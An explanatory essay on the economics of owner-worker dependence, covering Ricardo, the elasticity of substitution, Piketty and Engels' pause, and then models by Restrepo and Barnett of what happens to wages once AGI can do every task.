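# How owners, workers and states have depended on one another, and what changes when machines can do the work

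## Capital, labour and human capital, and the ways they have needed each other

For most of recorded history, the people who owned land, workshops and ships could earn little from them without other people's work. Rulers needed subjects to farm, pay taxes and fight, and the subjects needed land and tools that mostly belonged to someone else. Economists, sociologists and historians have studied this mutual dependence for centuries. Artificial intelligence (AI) and robots have renewed interest in it because they might make it one-sided. If machines can do the work, owners and rulers may stop needing workers, while workers will still need an income.

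### The terms, in one bakery

In a bakery with one owner and five employees, the building, the ovens, the delivery van and the software that takes orders are capital, because people produced them and use them to make other things. The owner's shares in the company and a bank's loan against it are financial capital. They are claims that give their holder the income from the ovens or control over them, but they do not themselves produce anything. Labour is the work the employees do. Human capital is the skill, knowledge and health that make their work worth paying for. Gary Becker's *The Age of Human Capital* cites studies that put human capital at over 70 percent of all capital in the United States, though that estimate is more than twenty years old.

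The labour share is the part of income that goes to pay for work. Suppose the bakery sells £400,000 of bread a year and spends £160,000 on flour, power and other supplies. Of the remaining £240,000, the employees receive £150,000 in wages, so the labour share is 62.5 percent. This figure depends on how the owner's income is counted. If she bakes alongside her staff, some of her £90,000 is pay for work. Counting £30,000 of it as her wage raises the labour share to 75 percent. Adam Smith described the same mixture in 1776, in *Of the Causes of Improvement in the productive Powers of Labour*, the first book of *The Wealth of Nations*. An independent workman who could buy his own materials, and feed himself until the job was done, earned both profits and wages. Smith thought such workmen were rare, and estimated that in Europe twenty served under a master for every one who was independent.

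### Why a skill is not a machine

An oven and a baker's training both cost money to acquire and yield income for years, so economists call both of them capital. Becker wrote in *Human Capital Revisited* that physical and financial assets can be moved away from their owner, but a person's knowledge, skills and health cannot. A baker therefore has to be present to earn money from her skill, whereas the bakery's owner can sell an oven without leaving home.

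Nor can anyone copy it. A second oven takes a purchase order; a second baker takes years of training, and at the end of them is another person, free to go and work for a competitor. (A written recipe is easy to copy, but a recipe is not a baker.)

Skill also cannot be inherited the way a business can. In *Principles of Economics*, Alfred Marshall rightly observed that a father who saves to leave his son an established business has much the same motives as one who saves to put his son through a medical education. But the first son inherits a going concern, while the second has to do the studying himself, and whatever medicine his father knew dies with his father. Marshall also noticed that hardly anyone except parents would invest much in a young person's abilities, so many first-rate abilities went to waste. A free person's skill is a poor investment for outsiders because they cannot own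 it afterwards.

The economist Philip Wicksteed pointed out that nobody can store work, except by embodying it in a material thing. A baker who refuses a low wage on Monday cannot sell Monday's work on Tuesday. This is why many workers cannot hold out for a minimum price.

A trained AI model has none of these limits. It is software, and so it is capital that its owner can sell, copy or leave to heirs. The worry about AI begins with this difference. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) describes AGI as something that stops functioning as labour and becomes capital, which its owners can expand without paying wages or bargaining with anyone.

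### What it means to depend on someone

A depends on B if, were B to withdraw, A would lose something that A could not replace on similar terms. This simplifies a definition in the sociologist Richard Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), in which A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants what B can provide or withhold, and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. Emerson left exactly how the two combine to be settled by measurement. In his example, an employee with other good job offers depends less on her current employer. Economists would say that she has a better outside option, meaning what she can get by leaving or refusing the current arrangement.

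Emerson then tied power to dependence in a pair of equations:

Pab = Dba
Pba = Dab

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. A's *power advantage* is its power over B minus B's power over A, and the *cohesion* of the relation is the average of the two dependences. Two parties with equal power can therefore barely need each other or be unable to separate.

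How much A depends on B varies with whether each is an individual or a group. If one baker leaves and the owner can hire another at the same wage, she hardly depended on that baker. If all five leave and she cannot replace them, the bakery closes. Much of the history of trade unions is about workers using this difference by acting together. Emerson listed forming coalitions as one way a weaker party can restore the balance, because a coalition denies the stronger party its alternatives.

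Bargaining power depends on how much each side needs the other and how long each can wait, so owners and workers can depend on each other and still bargain unequally. Smith thought that in the long run the workman might be as necessary to his master as the master to him, "but the necessity is not so immediate." A landlord or manufacturer could live for a year or two on his existing stocks, but many workmen could not last a week without employment. The law also favoured masters, since Parliament had passed many acts against workmen who combined to raise wages and none against masters who combined to lower them. Yet Smith also saw that workmen gained the advantage where demand for them kept growing, as in the North American colonies, because masters bid against one another and wages rose without workmen having to combine.

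Dependence does not imply fair treatment either, since a slave owner depends on slaves. In *A Neo-Marxist class analysis*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2004) defined exploitation as a relation in which one group gains from the deprivation of another and also needs the effort of the people it deprives. He argued that this need gives the exploited a real form of power, because people are "conscious agents, not robots" and always keep some control over how hard they work. Owners must therefore spend money on supervision and punishment, or on winning consent. This power may be small, and it is compatible with appalling treatment.

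Writers on both sides of politics have conflated being needed with deserving a reward. In his 1825 pamphlet *Labour Defended against the Claims of Capital*, Thomas Hodgskin argued that all the benefits credited to capital really came from labour, and concluded that capital had no just claim to its large share of the national produce. That conclusion requires a theory of justice as well as a fact about who needs whom.

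For any relation of this kind, it helps to ask who needs whom, whether those who are needed can withdraw, and whether they can be replaced. The bakery's owner needs bakers, who can quit. She can replace one of them quickly but would find it difficult to replace them all. A plantation owner needed slaves, who could withdraw only by flight, revolt or slow work, at terrible risk, and whom he could replace as long as traders had more people to sell. He needed them at least as much as the bakery's owner needs bakers. The outcomes differed because of how easily the workers could withdraw and be replaced. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes workers' present leverage as the power to withhold their work, and looks for something that could give citizens similar leverage after automation.

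### Where the dependence lay

Most plainly, owners needed workers to earn a return on their capital. New techniques also came from people, and according to one influential view, larger populations produced more of them. Rulers needed soldiers to fight other rulers and police to control their own subjects.

Political rights and public spending differ from the other links in that they may result from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives a strong version of this account, in which modern states serve their people largely as a by-product of depending on them, and mass schooling and broad political participation were responses to that dependence. It points out that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus, which is hard to dispute. The claim about schooling and political participation is a historical thesis, and other explanations compete with it.

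Owners and workers needed each other. Smith wrote that few people who tilled the ground could support themselves until the harvest, so a farmer advanced their keep from his own capital and took a profit in return. Most workmen in manufacturing likewise needed a master to advance them materials and wages until the work was finished. Marshall later made the point more generally, writing that capital and labour compete for employment but each also creates employment for the other, because their joint product is the only source of demand for either.

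The thesis about AI is that this two-way need could become one-way. Under full automation, machines *can* do every task needed for production, whether or not they do all of them. That ability is enough to end the owners' dependence, because an owner who could replace every employee at a similar price no longer depends on them, even if she still employs some. Workers still need food and housing, and unless they own capital or receive income from someone who does, they have nothing to exchange for these. In Emerson's terms, the owners' dependence falls towards zero while the workers' stays the same, so the relation becomes less cohesive and the owners' advantage grows. This happens because workers lose their power over owners, even if the owners' power over workers does not increase. If machines can also replace people in research, armies and government offices, the argument extends to rulers,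 and the concessions that rested on their need for people lose that support.

### Ricardo changes his mind

The economist David Ricardo reached an early form of this worry in 1821. His own wealth gave him little reason to side against owners. Edwin Cannan's *Ricardo in Parliament* describes him as a retired stockjobber worth three-quarters of a million pounds when he entered the House of Commons in 1819. That year he was still dismissing the fear that machinery would hurt workers, as Paul Krugman recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills* (2026).

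Ricardo had earlier reasoned that if machinery quadrupled the output of stockings and people wanted only twice as many, some stocking-makers would lose their jobs. But the capital that had employed them would still exist, its owners would want to use it, and human wants for other goods have no obvious limit. The workers would therefore find new jobs at the old wage, and everything would be cheaper. Two years later, in a new chapter for the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he withdrew the part about workers. He had assumed that whenever a country's *net* income (profits and rents) rose, its *gross* income, which also has to support the workers, would rise too, and he now gave an example in which it did not.

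A capitalist who farms and manufactures necessities has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities that support his workers through the year. One year he has half of the workers build a machine.

| | Before | While they build the machine | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine, at start of year | £7,000 | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Fund for wages, at start of year | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
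| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

In the year the machine is built, the workers produce the machine, worth £7,500, and only £7,500 of necessities. The owner takes his usual £2,000 profit out of the necessities, leaving £5,500 for the next year's wages. His capital is still £20,000 and his profit is still £2,000, which buys more than before if goods get cheaper. But he can now employ well under half as many people. Ricardo therefore concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was not based on "prejudice and error."

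The arithmetic assumes that wages come out of a fixed stock set aside in advance, an idea economists later gave up. Ricardo also qualified the argument heavily. He had supposed a sudden invention for clarity, but he thought real machinery arrives gradually and mostly absorbs new savings. He expected cheaper goods to help owners save more and use the savings to hire again. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. But he also described a case in which demand for labour falls even though output does not. A farmer who feeds horses with what used to feed fifty men may produce more in total and still need fewer men.

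Ricardo's friend J. R. McCulloch was dismayed. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) traces the answer he worked out that same year, now known as compensation theory: machinery lowers prices, lower prices raise demand, and the growth in production re-employs the displaced workers. In a letter of 21 June 1821, McCulloch told Ricardo that an owner would install a machine only if it made goods cheaper, but a fall in output would make them dearer, so the case in Ricardo's book could never occur. In his reply of 30 June, printed in *The Works and Correspondence of David Ricardo*, Ricardo granted the argument about prices but asked what became of the workers. If total output fell, fewer people had to be at work. He added that if machinery did all the work of labour, there would be no demand for labour, and "Nobody would be entitled to consume any thing who was not a capitalist".

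That limiting case is stronger than the worked example because it does not rely on a wage-fund theory. Krugman notes that economists still disagree about whether machinery was hurting workers in England in 1821, partly because the data are so thin. *Ricardo on machinery* (Freni and Salvadori, 2019) lists economists who have discussed the chapter, from William Whewell in 1831 to Paul Samuelson in the 1990s.

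Ricardo did not expect his limit to be reached because, as he wrote in the same chapter, people are needed to make machines and operate them. Marshall relied on much the same fact when he declared it impossible to substitute capital for labour in general. He said that bringing in machinery replaces one class of labour with another, the machine-makers, together with a longer wait for the result. How far owners can go in replacing workers before that limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital takes the place of labour. If machines could build and run other machines, neither Ricardo's reason nor Marshall's would hold. Goods would still become cheaper, as McCulloch argued, but only people who still had an income could buy them.

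## Why more capital used to raise wages

Ricardo's limiting case, in which machinery does all the work, has not happened. Since 1821 the industrial countries have accumulated vastly more machinery per worker, and their workers earn far more than workers did in Ricardo's time. One reason is that when capital grows faster than the workforce but still takes workers to run, workers become scarce, as they were in Smith's American colonies.

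### One oven too many

Suppose the bakery's owner keeps buying ovens for the same five employees. The second oven lets them bake rolls and loaves at once, and the third saves them some waiting, but the tenth goes unused because nobody is free to load it. Economists call this *diminishing returns*. While the number of workers stays the same, each extra unit of capital adds less to output than the one before. An extra baker is worth more to a bakery with idle ovens than to one without. If every bakery in town has more ovens than its bakers can use, the owners compete for bakers, so wages rise and the income from each oven falls.

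No single owner has a reason to stop saving, though. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, compares owners of capital to owners of oases in a desert. Anyone who digs a new oasis earns more, but slightly lowers the price the other owners get for their water. If they all dig until the desert is a swamp, they have many times more water to sell but earn less from it in total, and water users get the benefit. In Emerson's terms, owners who save in this way increase their own dependence on workers.

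### The formula, with numbers

Whether owners as a group end up richer or poorer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which John Hicks introduced in 1932 and Joan Robinson introduced independently in 1933. This elasticity is the percentage change in capital per worker divided by the percentage change in wages relative to the cost of using capital. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 5 percent more, it is 0.5.

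To trace the effect on incomes, economists use a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, trace the version with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) to a 1956 paper by Robert Solow. In a slightly simplified form it is:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)(AL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

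Y is output, K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of capital in production. A is the effectiveness of labour, which better technology raises, so AL is labour measured by what it can accomplish. σ (sigma) is the elasticity, and ρ (rho) stands for the fraction on the right. When σ = 1, that fraction is zero and a simpler formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, replaces this one. Under that function, capital and labour receive fixed shares of income, however much there is of either.

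Where firms compete, they pay for labour what a little more of it would add to output, and they pay for capital on the same principle. With A = 1, this gives:

wage = (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1/σ)
return on a unit of capital = a(Y/K)^(1/σ)

An elasticity of 0.5 means ρ is −1. With equal weights (a = 0.5) and one unit of labour, raising capital from 1 to 10 brings output to 1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5/1), or about 1.82.

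| | Capital = 1 | Capital = 10, elasticity 0.5 | Capital = 10, elasticity 1 | Capital = 10, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| Wage | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.04 |
| Return on each unit of capital | 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Owners' total income | 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.58 | 3.29 |
| Labour share | 50% | 91% | 50% | 24% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in capital cuts owners' income to a third of its former level and more than triples the wage. Output can never pass 2, however much capital owners add, because labour limits it. At an elasticity of 2, output has no such limit, and the same increase in capital raises owners' income more than sixfold. The wage still doubles, to 1.04, even though the labour share falls from 50 to 24 percent.

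With *a* and A fixed, extra capital never lowers the wage in this formula, whatever the elasticity. If capital and labour are perfect substitutes, the wage stays the same. Workers lose ground when the technology itself changes, as it did with Ricardo's machine.

### Piketty's claim

In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt it. The rich save more of their income than other people do and earn higher returns on their savings, so their capital grows fastest. But this widens the gap between owners and workers only if the owners' share of income holds up as capital accumulates, and that share rises only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor exceeds 1. Trammell reads Piketty as claiming that this elasticity has exceeded 1 for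 hundreds of years. Piketty and his co-author Gabriel Zucman had earlier thought that it was possibly much less than 1 in the 18th and 19th centuries, and that it rose well above 1 in the 20th and 21st as capital took more forms.

The evidence for an elasticity above 1 is better than some of Piketty's critics acknowledge. Across eight developed economies, the value of capital rose relative to national income over several decades, and capital's share of income rose with it. At an elasticity below 1, the share should have fallen. In the middle of the 20th century, Britain and France had less capital per unit of output than they had before or have now. At a low elasticity, capital's share should have been high in that period, but it dipped. The economists Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman attributed much of the worldwide fall in labour's share to cheaper investment goods, an explanation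 that also requires an elasticity above 1.

Piketty also denied that his case depended on the formula. "I do not believe in the basic neoclassical model," he wrote in a reply excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*. He used the model's language to answer people who think everything would be fine if the world worked as the model describes. That position is fair, but it leaves his forecast without a stated mechanism if the elasticity turns out to be low.

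### The case for an elasticity below 1

Most direct estimates of the elasticity are low. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) builds its estimate from data on individual American factories. When wages rise, a factory can install more equipment, and customers can shift towards factories that already use few workers, because those factories' costs have risen less. Together, these effects give an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing as a whole, slightly lower than around 1970. If modern capital had become more versatile, as Piketty and Zucman supposed, the elasticity should have risen.

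Any single estimate depends on difficult choices, especially about how to separate the effect of prices from that of new technology. In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) therefore pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They put the long-run elasticity for the American economy at 0.45 to 0.87, and rejected a value of 1.

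Gechert and colleagues collected even more estimates, 3,186 from 121 studies, and the raw average was 0.9, close enough to 1 to make Piketty's view seem plausible. They then checked for publication bias. If researchers reported every result, the imprecise estimates would scatter evenly around the precise ones. Instead, the less precise estimates tended to be higher, which is what happens when researchers keep adjusting a noisy analysis until it yields a large positive number. Correcting for this lowered the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to studies with better methods lowered it to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6. Gechert and colleagues admit that which methods are better is partly a matter of judgment, but preferring studies that compare industries rather than countries, and that use data on the return to capital as well as on wages, is enough to reach 0.3.

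The pooled studies disagree on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, and an economy with a value of 0.3 would be rather different from one with a value of 0.87. But at either value, accumulating capital lowers its share of income.

Capital's share of income rose along with the stock of capital, but Matthew Rognlie (2016) found that the long-term increase in large developed countries came entirely from housing. Outside housing, the recent rise only reversed an earlier fall. In the United States, income from housing, including owner-occupied homes, rose from about 3 percent of total income in 1950 to 7 percent in 2014. When houses become more expensive, the measured value of capital rises, and the owners' share of income can rise too. Because houses don't do workers' jobs, this can happen however easily machines can replace workers.

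Rognlie's other objection concerns depreciation, the value that capital loses each year through wear and obsolescence. Piketty was interested in net income, which is what owners have left after replacing what wears out. Suppose a machine worth £1,000 earns £150 a year and loses £100 of its value, leaving its owner £50. If adding more machines cuts those earnings by a fifth, to £120, she nets £20, a fall of 60 percent. Diminishing returns therefore reduce net income proportionally more than gross income. For capital's net share to keep rising, the gross elasticity has to be well above 1, much higher than economists have generally found.

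There is also indirect evidence. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, according to research that Trammell cites. He also points out that inventors have mostly tried to save labour. If a firm had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that could do the same jobs, making the robots 1 percent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. Inventors' preference for saving labour therefore suggests that labour has been the harder input to expand. The evidence from inventors is weaker than the factory data, since inventors have other motives, but it covers a much longer period.

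The mid-century dip in Britain and France still doesn't fit this account. Trammell offers several possible explanations, none of them proven. One is that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and another is that spending shifted between industries that use a lot of capital and industries that use little. But an anomaly in two countries doesn't outweigh the rest of the evidence, and Piketty was probably wrong about the mechanism. He was right that owners' share of income had risen. The rise came from housing, but the cause may not matter to tenants.

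All of these estimates come from economies in which machines needed people. They explain why accumulation has been "self-correcting", as the economist Albrecht (2026) puts it in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, but they cannot show that it would remain so if machines could run themselves. Trammell expects AI to push the elasticity above 1 and inequality to rise along with it. Albrecht finds the predicted rise in elasticity plausible.

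### Engels' pause

Even with a low elasticity, wages could rise slowly for decades. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels, the son of a textile manufacturer, accused industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. The economic historian Robert Allen concluded in *Engels' pause* (2009) that Engels had the facts of his own time largely right. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 percent, but the real wage, meaning what a wage could buy, rose by only 12 percent. On Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late 18th century to around half in the middle of the 19th, while the rate of profit doubled to more than 20 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent.

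Allen's explanation relies on the same low elasticity that makes accumulation good for workers. He estimated it at about 0.2 for 1810. Outside a few mechanised industries, employers had little scope to replace people with equipment, and each new job in a growing town also required more housing and streets. New technology made each worker more effective, which left capital scarce, just as adding workers would have.

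The formula shows how this can hold wages down. The example again starts with one unit each of capital and labour, at an elasticity of 0.5. If technology doubles A, the effectiveness of labour, output rises from 1 to 1.33, but the wage falls from 0.5 to 0.44 and owners' income rises from 0.5 to 0.89. If capital then doubles too, output reaches 2 and the wage reaches 1. In this example, workers gain nothing from the invention until owners have built enough capital to go with it.

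In Britain, it took decades for more capital to raise wages. By Allen's account, workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits and landlords about 14 percent of their rents. Higher profits therefore paid for more investment, which rose from about 6 percent of national output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By the middle of the 19th century, enough capital had accumulated for wages to rise with productivity. Allen's model reproduced the timing of this change, although he had fitted it only to the income shares of 1770 and 1860.

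He also ran the model with parts of the history removed. Without faster technical progress, there was no growth and no rise in inequality. Without population growth, the pause disappeared because there were fewer new workers to equip. But the population kept growing just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so population growth alone could not have caused the pause.

Some historians doubt that there was much of a pause to explain. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrected Allen's figure for growth in output per worker from 46 percent to 39 percent. Estimates of wage growth vary far more. Allen's 12 percent comes from a series by Charles Feinstein, and rises to 18 percent with Allen's own cost-of-living index. Gregory Clark's series gives 46.5 percent, which would mean that wages grew at least as fast as output per worker. The main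 weakness of older estimates is that they multiply a day's pay by a guess at the number of days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, tried to avoid this by using the pay of workers hired by the year, and their series shows a gain of 35 percent. Allen replied to Clark that even Clark's index shows a pause, and Crafts saw no good reason to prefer either of the more optimistic series.

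Crafts's more damaging criticism accepts the pessimists' wage data. Dividing pay by the prices of what workers bought shows how well they lived, but calculating labour's share of national income requires the prices of what the country produced, and Allen did not have a good series for those. The two sets of prices diverged because the prices of cotton cloth and other exports fell much faster than workers' living costs. From 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose by 43.9 percent. Earnings rose by 27.1 percent relative to living costs, but by 39.8 percent relative to the price of output, nearly as much as productivity. By this measure, labour's share rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas Allen had it falling to 44.4 percent. Profits did take a larger share, but at the expense of landlords. Allen's later work, which used tables of the social classes drawn up at the time,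 gives labour 56.6 percent in both 1798 and 1846.

Living standards lagged in both accounts, though the lag was smaller than Allen thought, and the fall in labour's share looks doubtful. If Crafts is right, food prices may matter more than Allen allowed. Allen treated bad harvests, the wars with France and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until 1846, as incidental. But expensive food would widen the gap Crafts found between what workers produced and what their pay could buy.

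National averages also hide what happened to particular trades. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes what happened to cotton weavers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work early in the 18th century, but only 300 by about 1795. The plentiful, cheap yarn still had to be woven by hand, so thousands of people, including many former spinners, took up handloom weaving, which was easy to learn and paid well. According to Crafts, a handloom weaver's weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Then factories adopted the power loom. Weekly pay was back at 75 pence by 1830, and the number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

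Acemoglu and Johnson argue from the weavers' fate that a machine can raise average output per worker while lowering the output that one more worker adds, which is what sets the wage. They think workers recovered only when industry began to create new kinds of work, on a small scale with the railways of the 1830s and widely after 1850. They also blame politics, since workers could not legally bargain together and fewer than one man in ten had the vote before 1832. Crafts's figures fit this account less well for the country as a whole than for the weavers. The lower middle class, whose growth he takes as a sign of new kinds of work, had already expanded from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. This growth did little for a fifty-year-old handloom weaver. Spinning machines had made his work more valuable because people still had to weave the yarn by hand, until the power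 loom could do it instead.

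## Wages and growth once machines can do every task

The power loom ruined the handloom weavers, but their children could take jobs on the railways or in offices that looms couldn't do. Under full automation, machines could do any new jobs too. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, worked out what would then happen to wages and growth.

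He makes two assumptions. The first is that the economy has AGI, so each kind of work can be done with some finite amount of computing power, or compute. The second is that the stock of compute available to run AI is limited at any moment but grows without end. For physical work, he counts the energy that machines use as part of compute.

### From a product to a sum

In Restrepo's model, people and compute can both do any kind of work:

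X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of one kind of work, such as baking. L and Q are the human labour and compute that go into it, and α (alpha) is how many units of compute it takes to match one unit of labour. If α is 5, then 20 units of compute do the work of four bakers. Before AGI, α is infinite for many kinds of work, because no amount of compute could do the job.

*Bottleneck work* is work that must expand, or become ever more expensive, if the economy is to keep growing. Restrepo's examples include feeding people, producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. *Supplementary work* can stay the same size while everything else grows, and its price will not rise without limit. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics. These examples are guesses, since the boundary depends on what people will want in the future.

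Owners of compute eventually use it for every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose they used a growing stock of compute for everything except deliveries, which they left to people. Production would keep doubling while the number of deliveries stayed the same, and goods would pile up in warehouses. One more delivery would become so valuable that it would be worth moving compute into deliveries, however much compute that took. The same reasoning applies to every other bottleneck. People may still do bottleneck work, but machines will do every kind of it too.

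Supplementary work can stay entirely human, because its price never rises far enough to justify using compute on it. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as a forecast, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility". It also doesn't help wages much, because restaurants would replace waiters who earned more than the cost of the compute to replace them.

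The change in what bottleneck work is worth also changes the form of the production function. While only people can make deliveries, output behaves like a product of labour and compute: each makes the other more valuable, and without either there is nothing to sell. Once compute can do every bottleneck task, an hour of human work provides nothing that the economy couldn't get another way. It merely frees some compute for other uses. Human work can therefore go into the same pile as compute, at whatever rate of exchange α sets. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output, so output is proportional to the size of the pile. If all work is bottleneck work, this gives:

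Y = A(Q + H)

Y is output, A is the output from one unit of compute, and Q is now the economy's total compute. H is all human work, measured by the compute it saves when each person does the work that saves the most. Restrepo shows that the economy eventually follows this equation whatever formula described it before AGI, as long as returns to scale are constant.

With A and H both equal to 1:

| | Compute = 1 | Compute = 10 | Compute = 100 |
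|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| Total wages | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Income of compute owners | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Labour share | 50% | 9% | 1% |

Workers earn what the compute they save could have produced. More compute doesn't change that amount, so the wage stays put while output grows with compute and the labour share heads for zero. (If AI also speeds up research, A rises and takes wages up with it, but the labour share still vanishes.)

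In this economy, the labour share also measures how much owners depend on workers as a group. If everyone stopped working when compute was 100, output would fall from 101 to 100. Under the Cobb–Douglas function, in which labour and capital multiply each other, output would fall to zero. Restrepo's title refers to this difference. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed."

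### A positive wage and a living wage

People who expect jobs to survive AGI often appeal to comparative advantage, another of Ricardo's principles. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the other can concentrate on whatever it is least bad at. Suppose an AI worker can bake 100 loaves or prepare 20 sets of accounts in an hour, while a person can bake 10 loaves or prepare one set. The person is a tenth as productive as the AI at baking but only a twentieth as productive at accounts, so she should bake. An hour of her baking saves six minutes of an AI worker's time, so somebody will always pay something for it.

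A human baker won't earn much once AI workers can bake too. If she bakes a tenth as much in an hour as an AI worker, her hour is worth £2 when the AI worker costs £20 an hour to run, and 10p when that cost falls to £1. She can't charge more, because customers could use AI workers instead. As Restrepo points out, comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialise. When a large country trades with a small one, the large country may make both goods and set their relative prices, as AGI would when trading with human workers.

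Whether she can live on 10p an hour depends on the price of bread. If labour is the only cost of making bread, competition from AI workers brings the price of a loaf down to 1p, and an hour's wage still buys ten loaves, as many as she could have baked for herself in that time. But bread also takes flour, and flour takes land. If the land needed for each loaf costs 9p, a loaf sells for 10p and an hour's wage buys one. If the land costs £1, she has to work about ten hours for a loaf. Comparative advantage holds in all three cases and guarantees her a positive wage, but that wage may not grow or be enough to live on.

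Firms may not divide tasks between people and AI by comparative advantage. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps and shows that a firm may do best to give AI several consecutive steps, including some at which people have the comparative advantage. Existing uses of AI fit this pattern, since AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones.

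### Why Restrepo's workers gain and Barnett's starve

Restrepo nevertheless proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. Suppose a small group of workers, with the usual mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before AGI. They would produce enough to pay themselves their old wages. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding to its output, which in a competitive market equals what they had been paid. Their move would therefore raise total output if their pay had fallen below their old wages. But competitive markets already arrange production so that no such move can raise output, so their pay cannot have fallen below their old wages.

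The proof covers only the total, so people in a particular trade can still lose badly while others gain. It still holds if AI workers become cheaper. If they become twice as efficient at everything, each person's work saves half as much compute, but each unit of compute produces twice as much, so the wage stays the same.

Restrepo's starting point is more open to question, because he compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all, whereas people today already work with much automation. In a *Discussion* (2025) of his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian cite evidence that wages have fallen where machines mostly took over the expert part of a job. They think it is unclear whether moving from partial to full automation would make workers better off.

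Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI is much gloomier. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), he guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below what a person needs to stay alive within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. His argument includes two inputs that Restrepo's leaves out, physical capital such as factories and railways, and land:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

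L is labour, which now includes AI workers. K is physical capital, W is land, A is the level of technology, and the exponents *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Barnett doesn't estimate the exponents. With 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, and no change in technology, the formula gives:

| Change in the economy | Wage (before = 1) | Rent on an acre (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the workers, same capital and land | 0.40 | 4 |
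| 100 times the workers and capital, same land | 0.63 | 63 |
| A million times the workers and capital, same land | 0.25 | 250,000 |

The first row shows Barnett's short-run worry. The number of AI workers can grow as fast as factories make the hardware that runs them. The world's stock of compute doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be an enormous undertaking. There would then be too little equipment for the number of workers. In the other two rows, capital has grown to match the number of workers, but the supply of land cannot.

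Better technology could reverse the fall. Technology would have to improve fourfold to restore the old wage in the last row. Barnett thinks innovation might well outpace scarcity for many years after AGI arrives, but he doesn't think it can do so forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply output per unit of input by 10^129 over 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

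The cost of running an AI worker matters here, though it did not in Restrepo's model. When wages in a farming society fell below subsistence, people died, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. AI workers don't need food, and if running one takes less land and energy than feeding a person, adding more of them remains worthwhile after the wage has dropped below what a person can survive on.

Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if some other fixed resource limits output, because the zone without AI would have to compete for that resource with the AGI economy. He says the total of wages and returns on land and other scarce resources would still rise, as it does in the table, though the gain could go to landowners rather than workers. He also expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Thompson and colleagues are less sure, and suggest that rare earth minerals, for example,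 might still hold back growth.

The two results are therefore compatible. Wages hold up if people and compute are the only scarce inputs, and eventually fall if another input is scarce, essential and impossible to expand. Barnett is more convincing about the very long run, since land cannot keep pace with computers indefinitely. Over the next few decades, the outcome depends on whether construction and invention keep up with the number of AI workers. His 1 in 3 estimate is only an informed guess, and it concerns wages alone. Barnett expects that people could live comfortably on investments, government support or charity, provided nobody takes these away.

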